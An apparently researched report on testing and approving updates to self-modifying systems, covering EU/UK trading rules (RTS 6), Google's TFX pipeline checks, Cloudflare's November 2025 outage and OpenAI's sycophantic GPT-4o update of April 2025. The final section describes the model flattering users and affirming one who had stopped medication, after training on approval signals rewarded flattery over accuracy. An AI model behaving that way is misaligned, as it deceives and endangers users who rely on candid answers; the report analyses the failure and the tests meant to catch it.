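In the European Union and the UK, a firm must retest a trading algorithm before making a substantial change to it, and get approval from someone chosen by senior management. This requirement comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the industry calls RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standards"). RTS 6 adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets. The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. Unlike the US market access rule, RTS 6 expressly covers software updates as well as the orders that follow. It applies both to changes that staff make and to changes that a model makes to itself.

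### Tests and approval before release

Suppose a firm wants to release a new version of an algorithm that splits large share orders into smaller ones, so that it reacts faster to price movements. The firm must first test the new version in an environment separate from live trading and used only for development and testing (Article 7). The tests have to show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, complies with RTS 6, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works when markets are under stress. The firm can use an exchange's or a software supplier's test environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

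The new version must also pass a *conformance test* with each trading venue it will use, or with the broker that provides the connection (Article 6). This test checks that the algorithm reads the venue's data correctly and interacts as intended with the venue's rules for matching buyers and sellers. The firm must repeat the test when the venue makes a material change to its systems. A conformance test cannot show whether the trading makes sense, because an algorithm that orders ten times too many shares can still send every order in the correct format.

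Article 10 requires a stress test to check whether the firm's systems can cope with heavy traffic. The firm runs twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and twice its highest trading volume in that period. A firm that measures by the day and had 40 million messages on its busiest day would test with 80 million. The test also covers monitoring and other controls, so it could reveal a screen that falls behind in heavy trading, as Knight's did. But the test is required only once a year, so a new version can be live for months before it is stress-tested in this way. The tests before release must also cover stressed markets, but RTS 6 sets no multiple for them.

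Article 5 requires someone chosen by senior management to authorise the release. The firm must also record when each material change to its trading software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Article 11 requires someone chosen by senior management to review any proposed material change to the "production environment", and the depth of the review must match the size of the change. Article 7 defines that environment to include the databases on which the trading systems depend. If the term means the same in Article 11, a firm that reviews its code but leaves its parameters in an open database, as Two Sigma did, does not satisfy the rule.

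The duties to test and authorise have one large exception. They do not apply to a model that only decides what to buy or sell, if people then place the orders without automation.

### Limits, alerts and the kill switch

Before release, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm may trade, on the price, value and number of its orders, on its positions, and on the number of venues it may use (Article 8). The regulation's preamble calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this point. For example, a firm might start the new version on five shares at one exchange, with no position above €100,000. This resembles a staged release, although RTS 6 does not set the stages or their length.

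Every order then has to pass the pre-trade controls in Article 15, which include limits on price, order value, order size and the number of messages sent to a venue. Firms must count each order towards the limits as soon as they send it, whereas Knight ignored outstanding orders. Another control, the execution throttle, disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times. A designated employee must then turn it back on. A throttle with a low enough setting on Knight's router would have stopped Power Peg.

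In a supervisory briefing of 26 February, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) set out how it expects firms to apply these controls. The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS nevertheless advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

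ESMA reads Article 15 as requiring hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks too. Suppose the hard block is €1 million and the soft block is €700,000. A trader who enters an order for €800,000 gets a warning and, if the firm follows ESMA's recommendation, must take a deliberate step to proceed, such as entering the order again. The hard block stops an order for €1.2 million. ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it. It also expects firms to stop traders from splitting a blocked order into smaller ones that pass. RTS 6 itself allows an exception for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, but the risk managers must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

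For algorithms that split orders, ESMA expects limits on the parent order and each child order, plus a running check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent. This check would have limited Knight's loss to almost nothing. ESMA gives the same reason for it, to prevent an algorithm from getting stuck in a loop.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor its trading in real time (Article 16). Automatic alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in that time. Staff who receive an alert have no fixed deadline but must act "as soon as possible", so the total loss still depends mainly on how quickly they respond.

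The kill switch in Article 12 must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. To cancel selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client produced each order. Cancelling does not reverse completed trades, and an algorithm that is still running can send new orders. Article 14 therefore requires separate arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorder and for managing its remaining orders and positions. The firm must test these arrangements every year.

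None of these articles requires the firm to keep an earlier version ready to restore. A rollback is a change to the live environment, so if it is material it needs a review under Article 11. Knight's rollback needed such a review, but a firm has little time for one during an incident. It can avoid this problem by testing and approving the rollback together with the update.

Once a year, the firm must assess its algorithms, its approval process and its compliance with the rules (Article 9). The risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies listed in the report.

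### When a change is material

Many of these requirements depend on whether a change is substantial or material. RTS 6 uses the terms "substantial update", "material update" and "material change" but defines none of them. ESMA's briefing defines a material change or substantial update as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, trading system or strategy. Because the definition covers any modification that "may" have these effects, a firm cannot wait to see whether the behaviour has changed before deciding whether to test.

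ESMA also lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting, including using an algorithm in a new market, replacing a data supplier, changing the kill switch, and retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. The briefing is unclear about whether every retraining needs a test. It states that firms must test after every material change, and retraining can almost always alter a model's behaviour, but "consider retesting" leaves the decision to the firm. A sensible reading is that the firm should use a replay threshold, like the one suggested for Two Sigma, to decide which retrainings need the full tests. ESMA does not suggest a figure for the threshold.

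ESMA notes twice, once in its discussion of AI, that a threshold can also let small recalibrations add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. Comparing each candidate with the last approved version, as suggested for Two Sigma, only partly solves this problem when the changes all go in one direction.

Suppose a firm recalibrates a model every week. It replays each new version on a fixed set of recorded market data and runs the full tests if the output differs by 2% or more from last week's version. Each recalibration happens to increase the size of the model's orders by 1%. No single change ever reaches 2%, so the firm never runs the tests. After 26 weeks the orders have grown by a factor of

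1.01²⁶ ≈ 1.295

or about 30%. In a situation where the tested version would have bought €100,000 of a share, the live version buys about €129,500. A pre-trade limit of €150,000 per order would not block these orders until week 41.

The total change depends on whether the weekly changes go in the same direction. If each 1% change were equally likely to go up or down, most of the changes would cancel out, and after 26 weeks the output would typically have moved by about 5% (1% times the square root of 26). Changes are likely to go in one direction when the model keeps responding to the same conditions. During a long calm period, for example, each recalibration may make larger positions look a little safer.

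If the firm compares each candidate with the *last tested version* instead, the difference reaches 2.01% in the second week and triggers a test. Over 26 weeks the firm runs 13 tests, and it never releases a model that differs by 2% or more from the last one it tested. This closes the gap ESMA warns about, but if the testers check only that each new version is close to the previous one, they will approve 13 small changes that together produce the same 30% difference. The tests also need a fixed standard, such as a maximum loss when the model is run on data from a past market crash.

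The firm should also apply the threshold to each share separately, because if orders for one share grow by 10% and those for another shrink by 10%, the average may not change.

### What ten British firms did

The UK's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has looked at how firms apply these rules. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA read their annual self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and met the firms.

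Firms generally released algorithms cautiously, in slow phases. They sent small pilot trades to the live market, and staff examined those trades closely before going further. When firms moved an established algorithm to a new market, many reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many of them an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's own servers.

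Most firms had a clear definition of a material change, although some had not documented theirs. Some reviewed changes that staff had classed as immaterial, to find any that should have gone through the full process. Without this check, a misclassified change would skip every later test. Other firms avoided the problem by requiring a senior manager to approve every change. Some also ran simulations frequently, rather than only for new algorithms and material changes, which gives them a chance to notice gradual drift.

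Testing was weaker. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market scenarios, and some firms tested without a formal written procedure. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations. Better firms chose periods of market stress for their test data and added new ones as they occurred. Even with good data, test results can be misleading if developers have tuned the algorithm to that data.

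The FCA gives few exact counts, mostly writing "some" or "many", and it does not report testing the controls itself. The review is therefore better evidence of which controls firms had than of how well those controls would work in an accident. More recent FCA findings on wholesale banks also include shortcomings in algorithm testing at individual firms, according to Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation*.

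The UK has not replaced its version of RTS 6, which the FCA's glossary entry *MiFID RTS 6* describes as part of UK law. The government is moving other rules derived from MiFID into the FCA's rulebook, under a plan in HM Treasury's *Next steps for reforming the UK Markets in Financial Instruments Directive* (2024). But the FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), which lists planned reforms as of May, includes no project to replace RTS 6. A later consultation, open for comments until 6 November 2026, proposes only to remove a short-sale marker from RTS 6's record-keeping requirements, according to National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions for the New UK Transaction*.

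### Models that learn continuously

RTS 6 is written for algorithms that come in versions, which a firm can test, approve and release one at a time. A model that learns continuously may adjust its weights every few minutes during trading, with no separate release. ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI.

The best argument that the rules do not suit a model that keeps updating itself is that they become either impossible to follow or a formality. A model that updates every five minutes over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day changes 102 times a day. Under ESMA's definition, each update could count as material, because it may alter the model's behaviour. Nobody could review 102 updates a day properly, so the approvals would become a formality, like Two Sigma's tickets. The record of who made each change would show the same name every time, and the model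 would change about 25,000 times between annual validations. Freezing the model between reviews is also risky, because a version that learned in a calm market may do worse in a crash than one that has adapted during the past hour.

The best argument for the rules is that saved versions make most other checks possible. Without one, a firm cannot replay the model, compare it with its predecessor, restore it or establish why it sent a particular order. ESMA interprets MiFID II and RTS 6 as requiring algorithms to be testable and controllable, and a firm can meet that standard without giving up learning. It can let a copy of the model learn in a sandbox all day, test the result overnight and release it the next morning, so that the live model is at most a day or so behind the copy.

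Some firms might prefer to test the learning process instead, by setting a range within which the model may adjust itself and checking its behaviour across that range. This works well for one parameter, which testers can set to its lowest value, its highest value and several in between. With 20 parameters, there are more than a million combinations of lowest and highest values alone (2²⁰), and a neural network has far more than 20 parameters. How the model adjusts itself also depends on future market data, which no test can include.

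For most trading models, a daily or weekly version therefore seems the better choice. A firm with a strong reason to let a model learn during the day could run the last tested version alongside it and limit the difference between their positions. If the tested version would hold €100,000 of a share and the limit is 2%, the learning version may hold between €98,000 and €102,000. To let the learning version move beyond that range, the firm has to test and approve a newer version. The limit restricts the model most in a crisis, when adapting quickly might be most valuable but an untested model could also do the most damage.

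Pre-trade limits, alerts and the kill switch work on any model, however often it changes, provided the limits do not shift with it. ESMA considers it good practice to update pre-trade limits during the day as market conditions change, where feasible. But if a firm set its maximum order each month at one and a half times the previous month's average order, then in the example of 1% weekly growth the maximum would rise from €150,000 to about €190,000 in half a year, and the growing orders would never reach it. It is safer to base the maximum on the firm's capital and risk tolerance, which do not increase merely because a model places larger orders. Article 15 prescribes both as part of the basis for a firm's overall risk limits.

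## Automatic retraining: Google's TFX pipeline and the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Outside trading, many companies already let models update daily or weekly without anyone approving each version. Uber has thousands of models in live use and retrains many of them that often. Its machine-learning platform runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month, according to *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, which its engineers posted in October 2025.

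Companies retrain models because the patterns in their data change. A spam filter trained on last year's messages will miss this month's scams. A person asked to approve each new version would have little to read, because the code is usually the same as the day before and nobody can interpret the new weights. The reviewer would end up comparing test scores with a threshold, which a program does faster. And if approval took a day, a model retrained daily would always be a day out of date.

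People write the pipeline and set its thresholds in advance, and the pipeline produces, tests and releases each version. This is self-modification in the strict sense if the system learns from records of its own operation, as a spam filter does when it trains on messages that users moved out of the spam folder. Engineers still design the model, whereas the AI agents that work on YouTube's ranking model also change its design.

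### Checking the data

TFX (TensorFlow Extended) is pipeline software that Google built around TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. Each check in TFX is a separate component. An email provider might use TFX to retrain a spam filter every night. The filter's *features*, the traits of an email it uses to make a prediction, would include the sender's country, the language and the number of links.

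A component named StatisticsGen summarises the night's messages, and ExampleValidator compares the summary with a *schema*, a description of what correct data looks like. The schema lists the expected features, their types, how often each must be present and which values it may take. ExampleValidator's pass condition is that it finds no anomalies, and TensorFlow publishes an exact test for each kind. If the schema requires a sender's country in at least 95% of messages, for example, ExampleValidator reports an anomaly when

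(messages with a country) / (all messages) < 0.95

Another component, SchemaGen, can draft the schema from earlier data. TensorFlow's guidance is for developers to review the draft, because it captures only basic properties. If they accept a draft based on faulty data, later data with the same fault will pass.

ExampleValidator can also detect *drift*, a change in the data from one batch to the next. For a feature with categories, such as language, it measures the largest change in any category's share. If Portuguese messages rise from 2% to 9% and English ones fall from 98% to 91%, the difference is 0.07, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05. For numerical features it uses an approximate Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Drift may have a harmless cause, such as the provider launching in Brazil that week, so developers have to choose the thresholds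 by experiment and from knowledge of the data. Comparing each batch only with the one before also misses slow drift, as weekly comparisons did for the recalibrated trading model.

An anomaly in the data does not necessarily stop a release. TensorFlow's *The ExampleValidator TFX Pipeline Component* describes ExampleValidator's output as validation results, and the sample code for releasing a model doesn't pass those results to the component that releases it. A team that wants bad data to block a release has to add that rule.

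### Comparing the new model with the current one

After training, the Evaluator component runs the new model and the current one on the same test messages. The sample settings in TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* have two conditions:

*a*(new) > 0.5

*a*(new) − *a*(current) > −0.0000000001

where *a* is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. The first condition is a fixed minimum. The second requires the new model to do at least as well as the current one, and does not apply on the first run, when there is no current model. The Evaluator marks a model that passes as "blessed", and the next candidate has to match the latest blessed model.

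Developers can apply the same conditions to subgroups of the data, which TFX calls *slices*. They can define a slice for each language, country, or combination of the two. The model then has to meet the conditions in every slice.

Suppose the email provider tests on 100,000 messages, of which 2% are in Portuguese. The new model is better at English and much worse at Portuguese:

| Messages | Number | Current model right | New model right | Change in accuracy |
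|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98,000 | 88,200 (90%) | 89,670 (91.5%) | +1.5 points |
| Portuguese | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 1,200 (60%) | −30 points |
| All | 100,000 | 90,000 (90%) | 90,870 (90.87%) | +0.87 points |

If the Evaluator checks only the overall slice, it accepts the new model, because 90.87% accuracy is above the 50% minimum and higher than the old model's 90%. If the developers add a slice for each language, the Evaluator rejects the new model, because accuracy in Portuguese has fallen. The fixed minimum alone would not have led to a rejection, since the new model's 60% accuracy in Portuguese is also above 50%.

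The overall figure hides the fall because each group counts in proportion to its size:

0.98 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.87

Even if the new model got every Portuguese message wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.8 points, and an improvement of less than two points on English messages would offset that.

Checking each slice separately can reject a good model by chance. The sample settings, written for a taxi dataset, divide trips by starting hour and allow practically no loss of accuracy in any slice. A new model that is exactly as good as the current one has roughly an even chance of scoring lower on the test data in each hour, so its chance of passing in all 24 hours is about 1 in 17 million (2²⁴). A team that copied these settings would reject many good models.

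The remedy is to allow a small loss in each slice, such as 2.5 points. If the two spam filters are equally good and disagree on 200 of the 2,000 Portuguese messages, a check with this tolerance would wrongly reject the new filter less than once in 3,000 nights. It would still reject a filter with the 30-point fall. But in a slice of 50 messages where the filters disagree on five, the same check would reject an equally good filter almost one time in five. Small slices need more test data, perhaps from several weeks, or a looser tolerance. TensorFlow's *tfma.MetricConfig* has a separate field for thresholds on individual slices, so a team can set different tolerances for different slices.

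The settings protect only groups that someone has defined. If the email provider had sliced its messages by hour instead of by language, the Portuguese errors would have been spread across the slices, and the new model could have passed in every one.

### A trial load, then release

A model with excellent test scores can still fail to load on the servers that run it. TensorFlow's *The InfraValidator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a check for this. InfraValidator starts a model server in a sandbox and tries to load the new model. The model passes if it loads within a time limit, which is 60 seconds in the sample code. In a stricter mode, InfraValidator also sends sample requests, and the server has to answer them. InfraValidator doesn't check whether the answers are right, so a spam filter that labelled every message as spam would pass.

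The trial's reliability depends on how closely the sandbox matches the live servers. If the sandbox has 16 gigabytes of memory and the live servers have 4, a model that needs 6 will pass the trial and then fail in use. InfraValidator does not check for such differences, so the team has to give the sandbox the same server software, settings and resources.

The last component, Pusher, releases a model only if it has passed the Evaluator's checks and, in pipelines that include InfraValidator, a trial load. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* describes the trial load as optional but recommended.

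These checks all come before release. Uber adds a *shadow test*, in which the new model receives the same live requests as the current one, but users see only the current model's answers. By the second half of 2025, more than 75% of Uber's critical online uses had a shadow test. By default, the test mainly checks for changes in the predictions. The new spam filter gives a different verdict on at least 600 Portuguese messages, but these are only 0.6% of all messages, so a shadow test would also need to compare predictions within slices.

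Uber then releases the model in stages and automatically rolls it back if errors, response times or processor use exceed their limits. A model that runs quickly and reliably would stay within these limits even if its predictions about Portuguese messages were wrong. Uber also monitors the predictions themselves. It reports that it now finds regressions within hours, whereas they used to last for days, but it gives no counts.

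### How a feature file took down part of the internet

Uber's engineers write that many severe incidents start with a change in the data that feeds a model. The outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 started that way. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, serves an estimated 20% of websites, and the outage disrupted the social network X, OpenAI's services and Spotify, according to International Business Times' *Cloudflare Down?* (2026). In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) called the outage its worst since 2019.

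Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot (an automated program). Website owners can block requests based on this score. The model reads its list of features from a file. A database query generated a new file every five minutes so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot. Cloudflare sent each file to every machine on its network without a person approving it.

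At 11:05 (all times are UTC), staff began to change the database permissions. The new permissions were correct and the query had not changed, but the query looked up the columns of a particular table without specifying which part of the database to search. Previously, the account that ran it could read the description of only one copy of the table. Now it could also read the description of the underlying copy, so the query returned duplicate columns.

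The software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare was using about 60, but the new file had more than 200. (In its post-mortem, Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.) The software crashed when it found too many features, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

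Cloudflare was also moving customers from an older version of this software to a newer one. The newer version crashed, while the older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away large numbers of real visitors.

### Three hours to restore service

The post-mortem gives two times for the first errors, 11:20 and 11:28. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, and staff began to investigate a minute later. They became confident at 13:37 that the feature file was the cause.

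One reason was that the network kept recovering. Staff were updating the database one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. Releasing the permissions gradually did not limit the damage, because a bad file from one part of the database still went to every machine. It made the failure intermittent, which looked more like an attack than a software fault. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks, and its status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. Some staff thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page.

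Once staff knew the cause, they needed another 47 minutes to stop the system from producing and distributing new files. In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, Cloudflare acknowledged that its own security systems had kept staff from tools they needed. Many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel depended on another Cloudflare product that the outage had disabled.

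Staff tested an earlier feature file at 14:24 and sent it to the whole network by 14:30, which restored most services. The rollback worked because the software could still read the old file, unlike at Knight Capital, where the old code misread the new orders. Staff had to stop the automatic updates before restoring the file, because the query would otherwise have replaced it within five minutes.

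According to the post-mortem's timeline, the main outage lasted about three hours, and the last services recovered at 17:06. The later plan lists the significant failures as lasting about two hours and ten minutes but does not give the start and end times.

### Which checks would have caught the file

A data check like ExampleValidator's would have caught the oversized feature file, if Cloudflare had applied one to it. Two anomalies on TensorFlow's list fit this case, if each row of the file counts as one example. One is a row count above a fixed maximum, which Cloudflare could have set at 200. The other is a row count that exceeds the previous file's by more than a chosen ratio, such as 1.5. Going from 60 rows to more than 200 gives a ratio above 3.3. The fixed maximum is more reliable here, because when one bad file follows another, the ratio is about 1 and the second file passes. Comparing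 each file with the last accepted file would avoid this.

Some seemingly relevant data checks in TensorFlow would have missed the problem. One flags a new column only if its name is not in the schema, and the extra rows repeated names that were already in it. Another limits the number of different values, which duplicates do not increase. A simple test for repeated names would have caught the duplicates.

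TFX's checks on new models would not have run. The Evaluator, InfraValidator and Pusher run when training produces a new model, and Cloudflare's model had not changed. Only the model's list of features had changed, and Cloudflare sent that list to the servers separately. InfraValidator could not have loaded the list anyway, because it accepts only models in TensorFlow's own format. Similarly, Two Sigma's checks on code had missed its parameter changes.

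A similar trial load would still have worked. Cloudflare could have loaded each new file into an isolated copy of the software that reads it, and the copy would have crashed instead of the network. A one-minute trial would have delayed each file by a minute, which is little for a file that is replaced every five minutes.

A staged release would have limited the damage even if nobody had foreseen the fault. Cloudflare already released its software this way, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, with an automatic rollback if something went wrong. It did not do this for configuration, including the feature file, and its system for distributing configuration reaches 90% of servers within seconds.

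### Treating a machine-generated file as untrusted input

The first remedy Cloudflare listed was to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input. Programmers normally check the length and format of user input because it may contain mistakes or an attack. Without similar checks, a program may use a faulty file from the company's own database after a change to the program that wrote it.

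The 200-feature limit was already a check of this kind, and it detected the oversized file. But the programmers had not written code to handle a failed check, so the software crashed. If it had kept using the previous file, Cloudflare's customers would at worst have had slightly outdated bot detection for a few hours. Monitoring would still be necessary, because a server that keeps rejecting new files will be using an increasingly outdated one.

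Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported in May that the company had finished the main repairs. If the software cannot read a new file, it now keeps the old one. If there is no old one, it lets traffic through without the bot check. Letting traffic through is sensible for a bot filter, but a login system that let everyone in would be worse than one that was down, so Cloudflare decided case by case how each system should handle a failure. A new tool called Snapstone releases configuration in stages, monitors the results and reverses changes that cause trouble. AI reviewers also check the company's code against written rules, one of which forbids live software from using the command that caused the crash.

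Cloudflare had distributed configuration quickly because attackers change their methods and the bot detector has to keep up. On 5 December 2025 it suffered a second outage, when another configuration change went to the whole network at once and disrupted 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Later that month Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release was rarely necessary. In February 2026 a change made under the repair programme, which automated a manual procedure, caused a further outage.

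According to Cloudflare, if the November file appeared again, the new system would detect the failure before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible for the newer software, because a crash produces errors that any monitor can count. The older software scored every request as zero without producing errors. To catch that failure, a staged release has to monitor the scores as well as the servers, as Uber's system does by tracking the distribution of a model's predictions.

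## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a regression that the tests did not measure

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). When another user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully" (Georgetown Law, 2025, *Tech Brief*).

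Unlike Cloudflare's bad file, which crashed the newer software, the GPT-4o update caused no errors for a monitor to count, and by most of OpenAI's measurements it was an improvement. OpenAI explained the failure briefly on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, add details and differ from the company on one important point.

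### How users' approval entered the training

The training for the update drew partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave to ChatGPT's replies, so the model's behaviour influenced its next version. To that extent GPT-4o was a self-modifying system, although people designed the update, ran the training, decided how much the feedback counted and approved the release.

OpenAI first trains an update on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favor replies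 that agree with them.

A simplified, invented version shows how such a signal can make a model worse. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*q* + *wu*

where *q* is a score for quality, *u* is a score for user approval and *w* is the weight on approval. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, because the user is disappointed. A flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

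| Weight on approval (*w*) | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the weight on approval passes one third, training favours flattery. If the model then switches to flattering replies, approval, the proxy metric, rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while quality falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

The table also shows how two changes that are harmless on their own can do harm together. Suppose two teams each propose a change that raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.3. Each team, testing only its own change, will find that the candid reply still wins, but with both changes the weight is 0.4 and the candid reply loses. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened with the update, which combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but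 OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Researchers already knew that people's preferences can reward flattery. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, that used 266 common misconceptions to test models trained to predict which reply people would prefer. These models often chose a convincing reply that confirmed the user's mistake over an accurate one.

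### What each check showed

OpenAI tested the combined model as well as the separate changes. It lists four kinds of check before a release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
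| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide and health | Passed |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and testing. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to come back daily to this version, which staff called HH. That evidence was also ambiguous, since users might have come back because the chatbot solved their problems or because it flattered them.

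Only the spot checks gave a warning, and the two accounts differ on how specific it was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the testers did identify sycophancy, the people deciding on the release had a specific problem to investigate.

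### Why the favourable numbers won

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It released the update because users in the trial responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for trusting the numbers. Testers sometimes dislike a model just because it is unfamiliar, and a company that stopped every release over a vague complaint would reject many good ones. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' unease had proved right before. The company also had a commercial reason, because the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure there by April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and HH did well on it.

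However, none of the numbers measured what the testers were worried about, so they were not evidence against the testers' concern. OpenAI could have postponed the release for a few days to test for the problem. Staff could have written 200 prompts describing flawed plans, run the current and new models on them, and counted how often each pointed out the flaw. The spot checks, which OpenAI called "vibe checks", were the most accurate check it had in this case, although the software developer Simon Willison (2025) took the name as more evidence that the AI industry runs on "vibes".

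### Why nobody had a test for flattery

OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy, but no test in the release process checked for it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with users who wanted to do harm, whereas flattery harms users who have asked for nothing improper. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although many more people were using ChatGPT for it than a year earlier.

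Tests for flattery already existed outside OpenAI. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. Georgetown Law also cites a *Financial Times* report from earlier in April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time would have helped with this fault only if somebody had used it to add a test for flattery.

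One way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model each factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to match the user's opinion. This test follows from the Model Spec, under which the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. An expert told Fortune (2025) that sycophantic models can give people different answers because of small differences in wording.

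Such a test might not have stopped the April update. A model can state facts correctly and still praise a terrible business plan or encourage somebody's anger. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but he also asks what the tests would have shown. A regression test that replays past successes has the same limitation, because it checks only the qualities that somebody has chosen to score.

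### Detection and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained in public about the model's absurd praise. OpenAI monitored early usage, feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.

Late that night staff changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The change took effect quickly but could only reduce the problem, because the tendency to flatter was in the weights. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

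A slower staged release would have exposed fewer people to the update, but only if OpenAI had watched the right signals. If OpenAI had expanded the release whenever thumbs-up ratings rose, it would have kept giving the update to more users because the ratings were good.

The rollback worked because OpenAI had kept a usable earlier version and because the flattery was so blatant that users ridiculed it within days. But the earlier version, a late-March update that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

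An A/B test between a new version and the current one cannot reveal a fault that both share. OpenAI, like the trading firm that recalibrated its model every week, needed a fixed standard to judge the update and to choose a version to restore.

Less obvious harm took longer to recognise. In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The *New York Times* later counted almost 50 cases in which somebody had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine others went to hospital. The newspaper does not attribute these cases to HH, which was live for only a few days, and could not establish how many would have happened anyway. They are still a reason not to judge the danger by the speed of the April rollback, because a user who is becoming deluded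 may like the replies and give no sign that anything is wrong.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its May account OpenAI undertook to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release. It would do so even when the evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment and the A/B results were good. This would have reversed the April decision, provided that those in charge took the testers' concerns seriously. OpenAI also promised to:

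- add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its A/B tests;
- give more weight to spot checks;
- let volunteers try some versions before release and comment on them directly;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

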